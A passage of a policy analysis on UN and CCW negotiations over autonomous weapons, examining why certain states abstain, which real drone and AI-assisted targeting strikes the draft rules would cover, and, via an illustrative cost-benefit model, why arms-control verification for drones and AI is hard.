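Eleven governments voted with Russia on Ukraine, but only Belarus and North Korea joined it eight months later in voting against the resolution on autonomous weapons. Some of the rest may have been among the nine that abstained. Cuba, Burkina Faso, Eritrea and Sudan, however, had neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in the three earlier Assembly votes, and Cuba had sponsored it. These votes are a rough test of loyalty, but they suggest that Russia's friends feel much freer to vote differently from it on autonomous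 weapons than on Ukraine, perhaps because Russia uses its influence mainly on the votes it cares about most.

Mali and Niger may have had other reasons for what they did in 2023. Mali was on bad terms with the United Nations and had ordered UN peacekeepers to leave by the end of the year. Its army had also just retaken the northern town of Kidal with the help of Russian fighters and Turkish drones, so its generals had recently seen what drones could do. But that may not explain Mali's position in 2023, because its army was still flying drones when Mali voted yes a year later.

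Mali and Niger may have switched because they moved closer to the African Group, which had supported a ban since 2018, or because different diplomats received different instructions. Neither the drones nor the alliance with Russia explains the switch. According to the United Nations record of the preparatory meeting, Ireland's delegate reported that in September 2026 Algeria called for negotiations on behalf of all the African parties to the CCW, which include Mali and Niger. A group statement does not need every member's active support, but a government that strongly objected could have kept its name out of it.

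Syria fits the Russian explanation better. It abstained in 2023 and 2024 under Assad, but not in 2025, after rebels had overthrown him. Israel kept striking Syria between those votes and hit hundreds of targets in the days after Assad fled, so the change of government matters more here than the strikes.

Even so, Syria had abstained rather than join Russia in voting against. It may have been following Iran, Assad's other protector, which also abstained. The new government in Damascus relies heavily on Türkiye, which has abstained every year. If Syria simply copied its protectors, it would have kept abstaining.

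### Strikes by invitation

Under international law, a government can allow a foreign state to use force on its territory. A strike made with permission does not violate the host state's sovereignty, although humanitarian law still applies. A government that has given permission therefore can't use the sovereignty argument that helped to bring Pakistan to Geneva.

President Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi told The Washington Post in 2012 that he personally approved every American strike in Yemen. In December 2013 a drone fired on a wedding procession near Rada and killed about a dozen people. Within days parliament voted to ban drone strikes, but the vote did not bind the president, and the strikes continued. Hadi's successors still hold Yemen's seat at the United Nations. The Houthis, who govern most Yemenis, have no vote there, and they have been the main target of American and Israeli strikes in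 Yemen since 2024.

Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, publicly thanked the United States after an air strike on Islamic State fighters in February 2025. The following month he offered Washington control of two air bases and two ports, though one of the bases and both ports were in regions his government did not control. An earlier American strike, near the town of El Burr in April 2018, killed a woman and her small daughter. The US military denied for a year that any civilians had died, then admitted it. The family has sought compensation and an apology, but the president has little incentive to demand these on their behalf.

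This can explain why Somalia and Yemen do not campaign for a ban. A government that loses ground whenever foreign air support stops will not want to embarrass the country that provides it. Such a government might welcome autonomous drones that could stay over a front line without occupying scarce crews. The Red Cross's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people would prohibit the type most useful against al-Shabaab, whose fighters have few tanks or radars.

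But neither Somalia nor Yemen has abstained, so inviting the strikes does not explain any abstention. Both are outside the CCW and have few diplomats to spare, which would keep them quiet in Geneva even if they disliked the strikes.

Nigeria wants rules on autonomous weapons but has also consented to a foreign strike on its territory. On 25 December 2025 the United States fired missiles at Islamic State fighters in Sokoto, in north-western Nigeria, with the government's agreement. A month earlier, Nigeria had joined the states that declared themselves ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons. Nigeria's own army has also killed civilians by mistake, including more than 80 people in December 2023, when an army drone hit a religious gathering in the village of Tudun Biri.

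Nigeria has been hit by only one set of strikes, so it is not a struck state in the sense that Somalia is. Its case still shows that a government can accept a foreign missile strike and also want limits on weapons that choose their own targets. Nigeria also has a large diplomatic service and fears that armed groups will get better drones, since Islamist fighters in the north-east have already attacked army bases with small ones. Somalia shares that fear but has far fewer diplomats to act on it.

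### Ukraine and the states that fear the same war

Russian jamming cuts the radio link between Ukrainian pilots and their drones, often in the last few hundred metres of an attack. By one estimate, Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, many of them to jamming. It is also short of soldiers, and in April 2024 it lowered the minimum age for sending conscripts to fight from 27 to 25. Ukraine would lose fewer drones to jamming if they could finish an attack without a radio link. If one pilot could launch ten drones that find and attack targets on their own, it would also need fewer people near the front.

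Human Rights Watch lists Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the Baltic states among those that abstained on the 2024 resolution. They are near Russia, have smaller armies than Russia, and expect to need every advantage against a Russian attack. Russia voted against the resolution, so neither side in the war in Ukraine supported it.

Giving up a weapon is harder for a government that expects an invasion. Cuba made this argument about landmines in 2023, when its delegate told a United Nations committee that it could not abandon them as long as the American "policy of hostility and aggression" continued. India, which also keeps mines, pointed to the needs of states with long borders. Russia's neighbours have reached a similar conclusion. In July 2025, Ukraine suspended its obligations under the treaty banning landmines. The three Baltic states left the treaty that December, and Poland left in February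 2026.

Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. Since 2024 both armies have flown drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot disrupt and which keeps the pilot in control. This solves much of the jamming problem, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag on trees. Every drone still needs a pilot, so the cable does not solve the shortage of soldiers.

The two-tier rules might not stop Ukraine from using the most common kind of automated attack either. Before the expert group adopted its description of an autonomous weapon, the chair said it covered weapons that decide which targets in a class to attack, according to the United Nations transcript. It did not cover attacks on a group of targets that soldiers have picked themselves, such as a particular formation. A drone that loses its link and hits the tank its pilot had chosen would probably not count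 as an autonomous weapon, while a drone that went looking for any tank would. But the chair also said the description depends on what a system can do, so a drone able to do both might count however its pilot used it.

The timing of the votes also weakens the argument from survival. Ukraine was already losing drones to jamming in 2023, but it did not abstain that year. By 2025, with the war still going on, Ukraine, Romania and the Baltic states had all stopped abstaining. But the resolution had changed. The 2024 version set up consultations in New York, while the 2025 version left the work with the CCW in Geneva, where these governments prefer to talk. They may have abstained mainly because they objected to a second forum.

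Poland is the exception. It joined the American draft articles in March 2023, but it abstained in both 2024 and 2025, while the United States voted yes and then no, so it was not simply copying Washington. In September 2025, before that year's vote, around 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and Polish and allied jets shot some of them down. Fear of Russia is a reasonable explanation for Poland's second abstention, but Poland also backed the British statement that talks must not prejudge their outcome, and that position would have led it to abstain anyway.

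In November 2026 Ukraine, like Iran, was reportedly willing to accept a new protocol. Bot Mutiny's summary again quotes no delegate and does not mention whether Ukraine would accept binding duties. Ukraine did not speak in the September debate on the mandate either. Ukrainian diplomats may have thought their country could fight its war under a protocol that restricts autonomous weapons without banning them all. They could also count on Russia to block it, and supporting a treaty that Russia opposes would not hurt Ukraine's standing with European governments. Until Ukraine votes on a text that would bind it, its reported willingness is weak evidence of what it would give up.

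### A treaty as another export control

Governments of the Global South have complained for decades that arms control keeps technology from them. Suppliers agree among themselves not to sell certain goods, as in the Missile Technology Control Regime, which dates from 1987 and covers long-range drones as well as missiles. The suppliers keep their own weapons, and buyers must prove they deserve an exception. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same effect if it gave rich states a reason to withhold cameras, chips or image-recognition software that farmers' drones also use.

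In September 2026, India's ambassador asked that any future rules not impede legitimate research and peaceful use, and that states avoid stigmatising new technologies, according to the United Nations transcript. At the same meeting, Maat for Peace, an Egyptian organisation, went further and called for transferring technology to developing countries so that no one could monopolise it.

Canada stopped exporting the cameras that guided Türkiye's Bayraktar TB2 after Azerbaijan used the drone against Armenian forces in 2020, and Turkish engineers developed a replacement. As a manufacturer, Türkiye now worries that a treaty could force it to share what it has built, which is why it has a reservation about source code and training data.

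Iran has even more reason for resentment. UN limits on its trade in missile and drone technology expired in October 2023, two weeks before it explained its abstention in the First Committee. The limits returned in September 2025, when European governments revived the old UN sanctions. But Iran did not mention being denied technology among its four reasons for abstaining.

Iran did make a related argument about another treaty. Like Pakistan, it objects to a ban on producing fissile material that does not cover existing stocks, as the United Nations transcript shows. Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem because states that have fought with them would keep the data and experience even if they destroyed the drones, while latecomers would have neither.

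Cuba's position suggests that this fear need not lead a government to oppose a treaty. In 2023 Cuba called the Arms Trade Treaty, which makes exporters assess the risk that buyers will misuse weapons, an "unbalanced treaty that favours arms-exporting States". It complained that exporters could manipulate the criteria for political reasons and so interfere with the right to buy arms for self-defence. Yet Cuba sponsors the resolutions on autonomous weapons and wants a binding protocol. It probably treats the two differently because a ban on using certain weapons would apply to every state, while export rules let some states judge others.

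A protocol on autonomous weapons could also address this objection by promising its members trade in software and sensors for peaceful purposes, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemicals. That promise might not convince a government that has lived under sanctions for forty years.

### Which explanations fit best

The best-supported explanation for holding back is an interest in making and selling drones. It fits Türkiye and Iran, which abstained in all three Assembly votes, and Türkiye has stated this interest itself. It doesn't hold for every state, because Pakistan builds armed drones and still demands a treaty. Buying remotely piloted drones, as Ethiopia has done, doesn't seem to be enough to make a state hold back.

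The second explanation is the need to survive a war. This motive is strong, and the departures from the landmine treaty show that these governments act on it. But it explains their votes less well, since five of the six states that abstained in 2024 stopped abstaining within a year.

Dependence on Russia ranks third among the explanations. It fits all four votes that Mali, Niger and Syria withheld, but Mali and Niger changed their votes on autonomous weapons while continuing to support Russia on Ukraine. Whether a state was invited ranks fourth, because it can explain the silence of Somalia and Yemen but not any abstention. Fear of being denied technology ranks last. India and Türkiye raise versions of this concern but have their own industries to protect, and Cuba complains about exporters' power but supports a treaty.

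Some of these motives cannot be told apart on current evidence. Iran would probably have abstained whether it wanted to protect its drones, feared losing access to technology, or distrusted a European initiative. Its votes would also fit a policy of siding with Russia, although an Iranian endorsement of a binding protocol against Russia's objections would count against that explanation. Ukraine's single abstention fits both a military need for autonomy and a preference for the talks in Geneva.

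Either gratitude for foreign air support or a shortage of diplomats could explain why Somalia and Yemen stay silent. Nigeria's example suggests the shortage is the more likely reason, because Nigeria also accepted an American strike and has the staff to take part in the talks. But Nigeria is only one case, and its government depends far less on foreign air power than Somalia's does.

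## Whether the proposed rules would cover the strikes now taking place

Somalia may also stay silent in Geneva because the rules under discussion would not apply to the strikes on its territory. The expert group's set of elements covers only autonomous weapons, and crews still choose the targets in Somalia.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The September 2026 text, as quoted by EJIL: Talk!, largely keeps the draft's description of an autonomous weapon but adds that the system must be able to attack "in a way that results in loss of life". According to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that only a system's abilities matter, not its main function or its makers' purpose. An exception covers attacks on targets that soldiers have picked themselves.

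Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon, but the adopted text covers components "operating together". In den Bosch said the meaning was the same. Aurel Sari, the lawyer who wrote the EJIL: Talk! article, doubts it. A launcher exists to fire its missile, but in a modern network one drone may spot a vehicle, a distant program may check the images and another drone may attack, and these roles can change from one hour to the next. The new wording, read literally, could make both drones and the program part of an autonomous weapon.

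### What the rules would ban and limit

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, written before the last round of bargaining, would ban the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are indiscriminate by nature, or otherwise cannot be used lawfully. It would also ban attacks on civilians, and any use in which the attacker cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires.

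Humanitarian law already prohibits everything the proposed rules would ban. The ban on unpredictable effects is the most useful of the proposed bans, because a commander would have to apply it to a particular weapon in a particular place. But the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) presents even this ban as a way of applying the existing rules against indiscriminate attacks, so an army that already obeys the law would not have to give up any weapons.

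Under the draft, states could also keep a few unlawful weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair took this exception from the treaty banning cluster munitions. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that one critic pointed out the chair had left out the treaty's reporting duties.

The limits on use would have more effect than the bans. Armies would have to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon could make on its own. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission, and soldiers would need a way to switch it off, or it would have to disable itself. A commander who sent a drone to hunt pickup trucks would therefore have to specify the road and the hours, and perhaps limit it to one attack. But the negotiators set no figures, and at the group's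 final session the Red Cross pointed out that the draft had no maximum area or time, according to the United Nations transcript. A commander could allow the drone two days over a whole province and argue that its effects were still foreseeable.

Several of these provisions changed in the months before adoption, and most of the changes made them weaker.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Later change |
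|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" in the adopted text |
| Law that users must follow | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict, by the chair's account of the adopted text |
| Permitted targets | Military objects only | Limit missing from the July 2026 draft |
| Number of attacks | One of the things armies should limit | Missing from the chair's August proposals |
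| Testing | Should include realistic simulations | "Realistic" missing from a draft at the final session |
| Legal reviews of new weapons | States "should" conduct them | States "must" conduct them, which Türkiye reads as repeating existing duties |

The new word order in the phrase about human judgement matters because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Israel's delegate welcomed the change, saying that the old phrase could suggest that a person must supervise a weapon throughout its operation. Britain's delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control". Varella reports that in March the United States had wanted to replace "control" altogether, proposing "good faith human judgement and care".

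The best practical reason against constant supervision, given by Singapore's delegate, is that air defences must act within seconds. But this doesn't justify loosening the link between "human" and "control", because a person can control such a system by deciding beforehand where, when and against what it may fire. The Red Cross similarly holds that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly at every moment.

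The drafts never included the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Austria's delegate complained after the adoption that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the United Nations record. Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text gave states enough to start negotiating.

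### A drone strike in Somalia

In the American strike that killed a mother and daughter near El Burr, a crew watched a vehicle, decided it was a target and fired. People made each of these decisions, so the set of elements would not have applied. Even if every state adopted the whole text as a treaty, the United States could carry out the same strike again without violating the treaty.

The December draft would require states to maintain effective procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law. The family could have used such procedures during the year of American denials. But this requirement, like the rest of the draft, would apply only to incidents involving autonomous weapons.

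### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine they had spent about twenty seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man. They said they knew the program was wrong about one time in ten. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

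The set of elements would not cover Lavender on either account. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that the group's description leaves out software that supports targeting decisions, such as the systems Israel reportedly used in Gaza. A person's approval also counts as human intervention, even if it takes only twenty seconds.

The same applies to Maven, the American system involved in the attack on the school in Minab, because people reviewed its data. Varella reports that the US military also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in its war on Iran. Anthropic prohibits using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused to change its terms, the US government designated it a "supply chain risk", but the military kept using the model. Neither Anthropic's ban nor the group's description rules out helping people choose targets.

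OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, then made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Under the reported wording, its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The promise therefore applies only where a rule requires human control, and the United States opposes a treaty that would create such a rule.

The December draft included measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. An officer with twenty seconds to review each name is clearly at risk of it. But this clause also covers only autonomous weapons, so it doesn't apply to officers who approve a list produced by a program.

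Sari's reading of "operating together" could bring some targeting software under the proposed rules. If a program like Lavender sent its list straight to loitering munitions that attacked without approval, it might count as a component of an autonomous weapon. The same program would not be covered if an officer and a bomber crew stood between the list and the attack. A government could therefore avoid the rules by having a person approve nearly every target. Bangladesh's delegate raised a related concern at the final session, warning that human involvement must not become merely "remote or procedural".

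### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In Libya in 2020, Kargu drones reportedly hunted troops of Khalifa Haftar, the commander who controlled the east of the country, as they retreated with their supply convoys. The UN panel of experts attributed the attacks to drones or autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2".

The panel left open whether the Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone had carried out a particular attack, and it did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. Many news reports nevertheless treated the incident as the first time a machine had decided by itself to kill someone.

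The set of elements would make the dispute between the panel and the manufacturer, STM, less important. If the Kargu-2 could find and attack people by itself, it would fit their description even if the operators in Libya had not used that ability. Someone would still have to find out what the software could do, and Türkiye's reservation about source code would make that harder.

But even if the text covered the Kargu-2, it would not ban the drone. Retreating soldiers are lawful targets unless they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. To change much in Libya, the group would have had to include two of the Red Cross's proposals. One, a ban on weapons that target people, would have ruled out using the Kargu-2 against the soldiers. The other, which would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, would have protected many of the supply trucks, since armies often use ordinary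 civilian trucks.

The Red Cross argues for the ban on the grounds that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of hitting the wounded or those trying to surrender. That argument fits the Libyan case well, since a retreating column is likely to contain both. But a treaty might not have kept the Kargu-2 out of Libya, because several governments ignored the binding arms embargo the UN had imposed on the country in 2011.

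### A jammed drone in Ukraine

If a Ukrainian drone loses its radio link and still hits the vehicle its pilot had marked, the strike probably falls under the exception for targets that soldiers have picked.

During the final session, delegations argued over wording that could have changed this result. Brazil had proposed a reference to the moment of engagement, and a delegate quoted in a United Nations transcript supported it. According to another United Nations transcript, a different delegation objected that this would add a condition and that what mattered was who determined the target. If personnel had to determine the moment of attack as well as the target, the jammed drone might count as autonomous, because its pilot could do nothing after the link failed. The understanding that in den Bosch recorded before the adoption referred only to who had determined the targets.

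The Red Cross and several delegations also wanted the exception to cover a "group of specific targets", but In den Bosch's recorded understanding uses "specific group of targets". Under that wording, a pilot could mark a column of five vehicles and let the drone choose one of them without the rules applying. Under the Red Cross's wording, the pilot would arguably have to pick out each vehicle.

The rules are harder to apply to a drone that can select targets itself. If the vehicle the pilot marked disappears behind smoke, the software may search for anything similar and select a farmer's tractor. In that case, a machine has selected the target. But if the same drone hits the marked vehicle without ever using this function, the chair's two statements conflict, and states could defend either reading. His emphasis on capability would bring the drone under the rules, while his explanation of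 the exception would leave the attack outside them.

If the rules did cover such a drone, its users could probably meet most of the limits in the December draft. The pilot has already chosen a small area, and the battery limits the flight to minutes. The pilot could not switch off a drone that had lost its link, but the draft would let armies use a self-destruct mechanism instead.

### What the text is worth to a struck state

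The set of elements would have changed very little about the strikes that most struck states have already suffered. A treaty is therefore worth less to governments with few diplomats, even if they sympathise with its aims. They would have to use time and political favours to address a weapon they may not yet have faced, while attacks by the drones they already know continued.

A treaty could still be worth having before autonomous weapons become common. Jamming and a shortage of crews are pushing Russia and Ukraine towards autonomous drones, and drones developed in one war soon appear in others. If armies in Africa and the Middle East buy autonomous drones within a few years, limits on the area, duration and targets of their attacks would matter much more to the people living there. A state hit by remote strikes therefore has to guess how quickly armies will stop using crews.

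The gap also explains some of the demands for wider rules. SIPRI reports that some participants want to include targeting software because they think it raises similar legal and humanitarian concerns. They argue that the group's mandate, which covers "emerging technologies in the area of" autonomous weapons, is broad enough to include it. The Iranian Red Crescent also wants wider rules and has proposed an annex to the Geneva Conventions. Stop Killer Robots warns that focusing on compliance with existing law could draw attention away from the broader importance of human control over the use of force.

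Few governments of struck states have themselves called in Geneva for rules that cover more than autonomous weapons. Pakistan's 2023 proposal covered only those weapons, and Pakistan has reason to keep the scope narrow now that its own crews fly drones over Afghanistan. Most of the pressure for wider scope has come from researchers, campaigners and relief organisations.

Wider rules would also be harder to write, because targeting software may be a map, a phone database or a program that summarises reports rather than a weapon. A useful rule would have to govern how officers work, for example by setting a minimum time for checking each name or requiring two independent sources. Armies would find such a rule intrusive, and it would be almost impossible for outsiders to verify. Adding it to the Geneva talks would give opponents of a treaty another reason to reject one.

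### The separate talks on military AI

Governments discuss targeting software mainly in other talks, which cover every military use of AI. None of these talks has produced a binding rule.

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Klare reports that the five opponents in the First Committee were Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Nearly all the African, Asian and European states that voted were in favour, including China, India, Pakistan and Türkiye.

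The resolution encourages states to address the "opportunities and challenges" of military AI and arranges three days of exchanges in 2026, which the UN disarmament office was to summarise for the Assembly that autumn. A government could vote for it and keep using a program like Lavender as before.

The Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsor the resolution, also started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. Israel attended but did not sign. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, which Kenya co-hosted, about 60 governments endorsed the "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. The blueprint's supporters agreed that people remain responsible for the use of AI in war and that humans should keep control over decisions to use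 nuclear weapons.

Support fell sharply at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine. They committed to clear chains of command, testing, training and risk assessments. These measures would apply to targeting software as well as weapons, so the declaration covers more of the strikes now taking place than the Geneva text does. But the United States, which used Maven in Iran a few weeks later, did not sign it, and neither did China.

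The United States had launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in 2023. Nearly 60 governments have endorsed it. Most are in Europe, and others are American partners in Asia and the Pacific, such as Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore. The few in Africa and Latin America include Liberia, Malawi, Morocco and the Dominican Republic. Of the nine states that are struck but do not strike others, only Libya has endorsed it. China, Russia, India and Pakistan have not endorsed it either.

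Governments that endorse the declaration promise to check that new systems are legal, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, reduce unintended bias, train users, test systems throughout their working life and be able to switch off those that do not behave as intended. The declaration expressly includes software that supports decisions, so on paper it covers Lavender and Maven, which the Geneva text does not.

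Israel and the United States both endorsed the declaration. Each government judges for itself whether it has kept its promises, and the declaration gives the families of those killed in Gaza or Minab no right to an explanation. It applies to more of the strikes than a treaty would, but the governments that carry them out can leave it whenever they like, so a Somali or Lebanese diplomat has little reason to prefer it.

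## Why a state that only strikes gains little from a treaty

A ban on autonomous weapons would protect Somalis from the United States only if the United States gave something up, and Somalia has little to offer in return. A small model shows how much of the disagreement over a ban this imbalance can explain.

### What a ban is worth to each state

A treaty that banned autonomous weapons, bound every state and worked perfectly would give each government some safety, because no other state could use the weapons against it. But each government would lose the military advantage of having its own autonomous weapons, and it would have to let foreign inspectors examine its drones and software.

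For any one state, the value of the ban is

pL − g − v

where p is the chance that another state would use the weapon against it, L is the harm if that happens, g is the military gain it gives up, and v is the cost of the inspections, including any secrets that inspectors learn. The numbers below are inventions for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. L is 40 throughout, so the states differ only in how exposed they are and how much they give up.

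| State | p | Harm avoided (p × 40) | g | v | Value of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only strikes | 0.05 | 2 | 10 | 1 | −9 |
| Only struck | 0.5 | 20 | 1 | 1 | +18 |
| Does both | 0.15 | 6 | 6 | 1 | −1 |

The striking state faces only a one-in-twenty chance of attack, so a treaty spares it very little harm, and it gives up a weapon it expects to use. The struck state has almost nothing to give up and avoids ten times as much harm.

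A state that both strikes and is struck is nearly indifferent to a treaty, and raising its risk from 0.15 to 0.2 would change the treaty's value to it from −1 to +1. Among real states of this kind, Pakistan demands a treaty, Iran abstained for three years and Russia votes against. Values near zero would fit almost any voting record, including this one, so the votes only weakly support the model.

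The striking state would break even only if p × 40 equaled 11, which means a risk of 0.275, more than five times the risk it faces. Dropping the inspections would not help much, because the state would still lose 8.

### Paying the striking state to join

The striking state would lose 9 from the ban and the struck state would gain 18, so together they would gain 9. If the struck state gave the striking state something worth between 9 and 18, both would be better off. At 12, for example, the striking state would gain 3 overall and the struck state would gain 6.

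Struck states can rarely make such a payment. Somalia's federal budget for 2024 was about $1 billion, most of it from foreign donors, and the Pentagon spends that much in about half a day. Somalia could also offer air bases and ports, but its president already offered Washington two of each in 2025 to keep American support, and he could hardly use them again to get limits on American drones. The harm in the model also falls mainly on villagers, while the payment would come from a government that may want the strikes to continue.

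Several struck states could split the payment. If nine of them paid 1 each, they would cover one striking state's loss and still have 17 each. But a ban that bound the United States would protect Yemen whether or not Yemen had paid, so each government would have a reason to wait for the others to pay. The striking state could also take the payment and leave the treaty later, and other governments might start building the weapon in the hope of being paid to stop.

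*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) cites research showing that some states without nuclear weapons won concessions from Washington or Moscow for joining the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those states had bargaining power because the superpowers feared they would build a bomb. Few states hit by remote warfare have an autonomous weapons programme that Washington would offer concessions to end.

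### A treaty without the striking states

Suppose the struck states sign a treaty with other willing governments, and the striking states stay out. The treaty might still lower a struck state's risk a little, for instance because a neighbour gives up the weapon or a supplier stops selling it. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.45, the struck state avoids harm worth 0.05 × 40 = 2. Its own costs are also 2, so its net gain is zero.

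The result depends on who joins. If p fell to 0.4, the struck state would come out 2 ahead. One large exporter joining could lower p that far more easily than a dozen states without drones. Türkiye, for example, has supplied armed drones to at least ten African countries since the beginning of 2022, according to Drone Wars' *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). Those drones have human operators, so the gain from Türkiye joining would come from limits on what its companies sell next, but Türkiye opposes a binding treaty.

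### Enemies who can hurt each other

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two American strategists, argued in 1961 that arms control rests on an interest that even enemies share. Schelling's *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), first published in 1960, gives surprise attack as an example. If the United States and the Soviet Union both made such an attack harder to launch, each would have less reason to strike first out of fear. A general could therefore support the measures for purely military reasons, "collaborating with our enemies" to improve his own side's position.

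Reciprocal restraint holds only when each side fears the same weapon in the other's hands. The Soviet Union could destroy American cities, but Somalia cannot threaten the drone crews in Nevada, so American restraint in Somalia would make the United States almost no safer.

Parties to a ceasefire can usually hurt each other, so limits between two armies on one front line may be easier to reach than a worldwide ban. *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, offers mediators and monitors practical options for dealing with drones in such agreements. But these limits would not help a state that cannot reach its attacker.

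Mutual danger is not always enough to make a state support arms control either. In November 2026 the UN's First Committee voted on a resolution on regional control of conventional arms, moved by Pakistan and Belarus. According to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026), 180 states voted in favour and only India and Israel voted against. India, which had exchanged drone and missile strikes with Pakistan the year before, cited cross-border security concerns.

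In a war over Taiwan, Chinese autonomous weapons could attack American ships and bases, so the United States faces far more risk from China than from any state hit by remote warfare. If that risk raised p to 0.3, the ban would be worth +1 to the United States. The best argument that Americans would gain from a treaty is therefore about China. But a treaty between the United States and China would need more convincing inspections than one between friendly states, and neither military likes to admit inspectors.

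### How much an inspector would see

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating only partly explains why rivals do not limit their weapons, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. They ask why states so often refuse inspections.

Their model has two states. One might build a weapon, and the other offers it concessions on whatever they dispute if it refrains. Inspections have to reveal enough for the second state to catch cheating, or the first will cheat. But what inspectors see on a military base may also help the second state to attack it. If inspectors reveal too much, the second state does better by taking the information and breaking the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

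the least openness that deters cheating ≤ the most openness that is safe to allow.

In this model, a deal can be impossible because inspectors would see other secrets besides the banned weapon. If they could see only the weapon, some deal would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. The inspectors could therefore never reassure Washington, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count without their owners' permission.

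Coe and Vaynman show that this trade-off came up in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. It may not have decided the outcome each time, since governments that dislike a deal can also use secrecy as an excuse to reject it.

Their theory also suggests that a struck state would gain little from a treaty even if inspections were perfect. In their model, a deal is valuable because it spares both sides an arms race or a war. If the weaker state can neither build up its own forces nor fight back, it puts up with the weapon, and the deal saves only what the stronger state would have spent on building it. The main obstacle to a deal between the United States and Somalia is therefore their unequal exposure, while between the United States and China it is secrecy.

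### Why drones and AI are hard to check

Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 kinds of weapon to find which technologies make the problem worst. They assessed how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Inspectors have to examine a technology closely when the two versions look alike, and if it is also in wide use, that inspection exposes much besides the weapon.

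They place drones from 2006 to 2020 in a "dead zone", where both problems are severe. An inspector who visited a civilian factory to confirm that it was not building armed drones would also learn how many military drones it could produce in a war, which buildings to bomb, and how its power systems work. Cyber weapons, motor vehicles, biotechnology since the 1950s and space technology since 1970 are in the same zone. The only agreement they found there is the treaty banning biological weapons, which has no formal verification system. Five technologies are a small sample, but none of them gives reason to hope for an agreement on autonomous drones.

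They expect AI to be at least as difficult, because any sign of its military purpose lies in the code, and reading the code could reveal other weapons and commercial products that use it.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that experts built for a 1987 treaty, which banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. The detector told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, with little disruption to Soviet forces. No equivalent exists for AI systems, and researchers cannot yet interpret a trained model well enough to satisfy all the experts, let alone a suspicious government. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, think it may be too early for AI arms control. In the meantime, governments could use confidence-building measures, sharing information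 to reduce risk without agreeing on limits.

Much of the recent work on verification is about large-scale AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for example, sets out checks that rely partly on monitoring computing power. A program that recognises pickup trucks needs far less computing power, so checks on large data centres would probably miss it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers inspections of military factories and rates them as highly feasible, but says a lack of political will and the loss of privacy are likely barriers. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to AI, rates limits on developing superintelligence as more promising than controlling AI in general, which it calls "unlikely to succeed".

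States often sign arms control agreements without inspectors. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, nearly 40% of which had no oversight at all. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues conclude that agreements with independent verification need some trust between states that can badly hurt each other. A treaty without inspectors would bring v close to zero, but some members would then cheat, so p would fall by less.

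Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting armies' use of the technology rather than their possession of it. The expert group's limits on the area and duration of attacks are an example. But other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done, and the damage would usually be in a struck state.

### What the model leaves out

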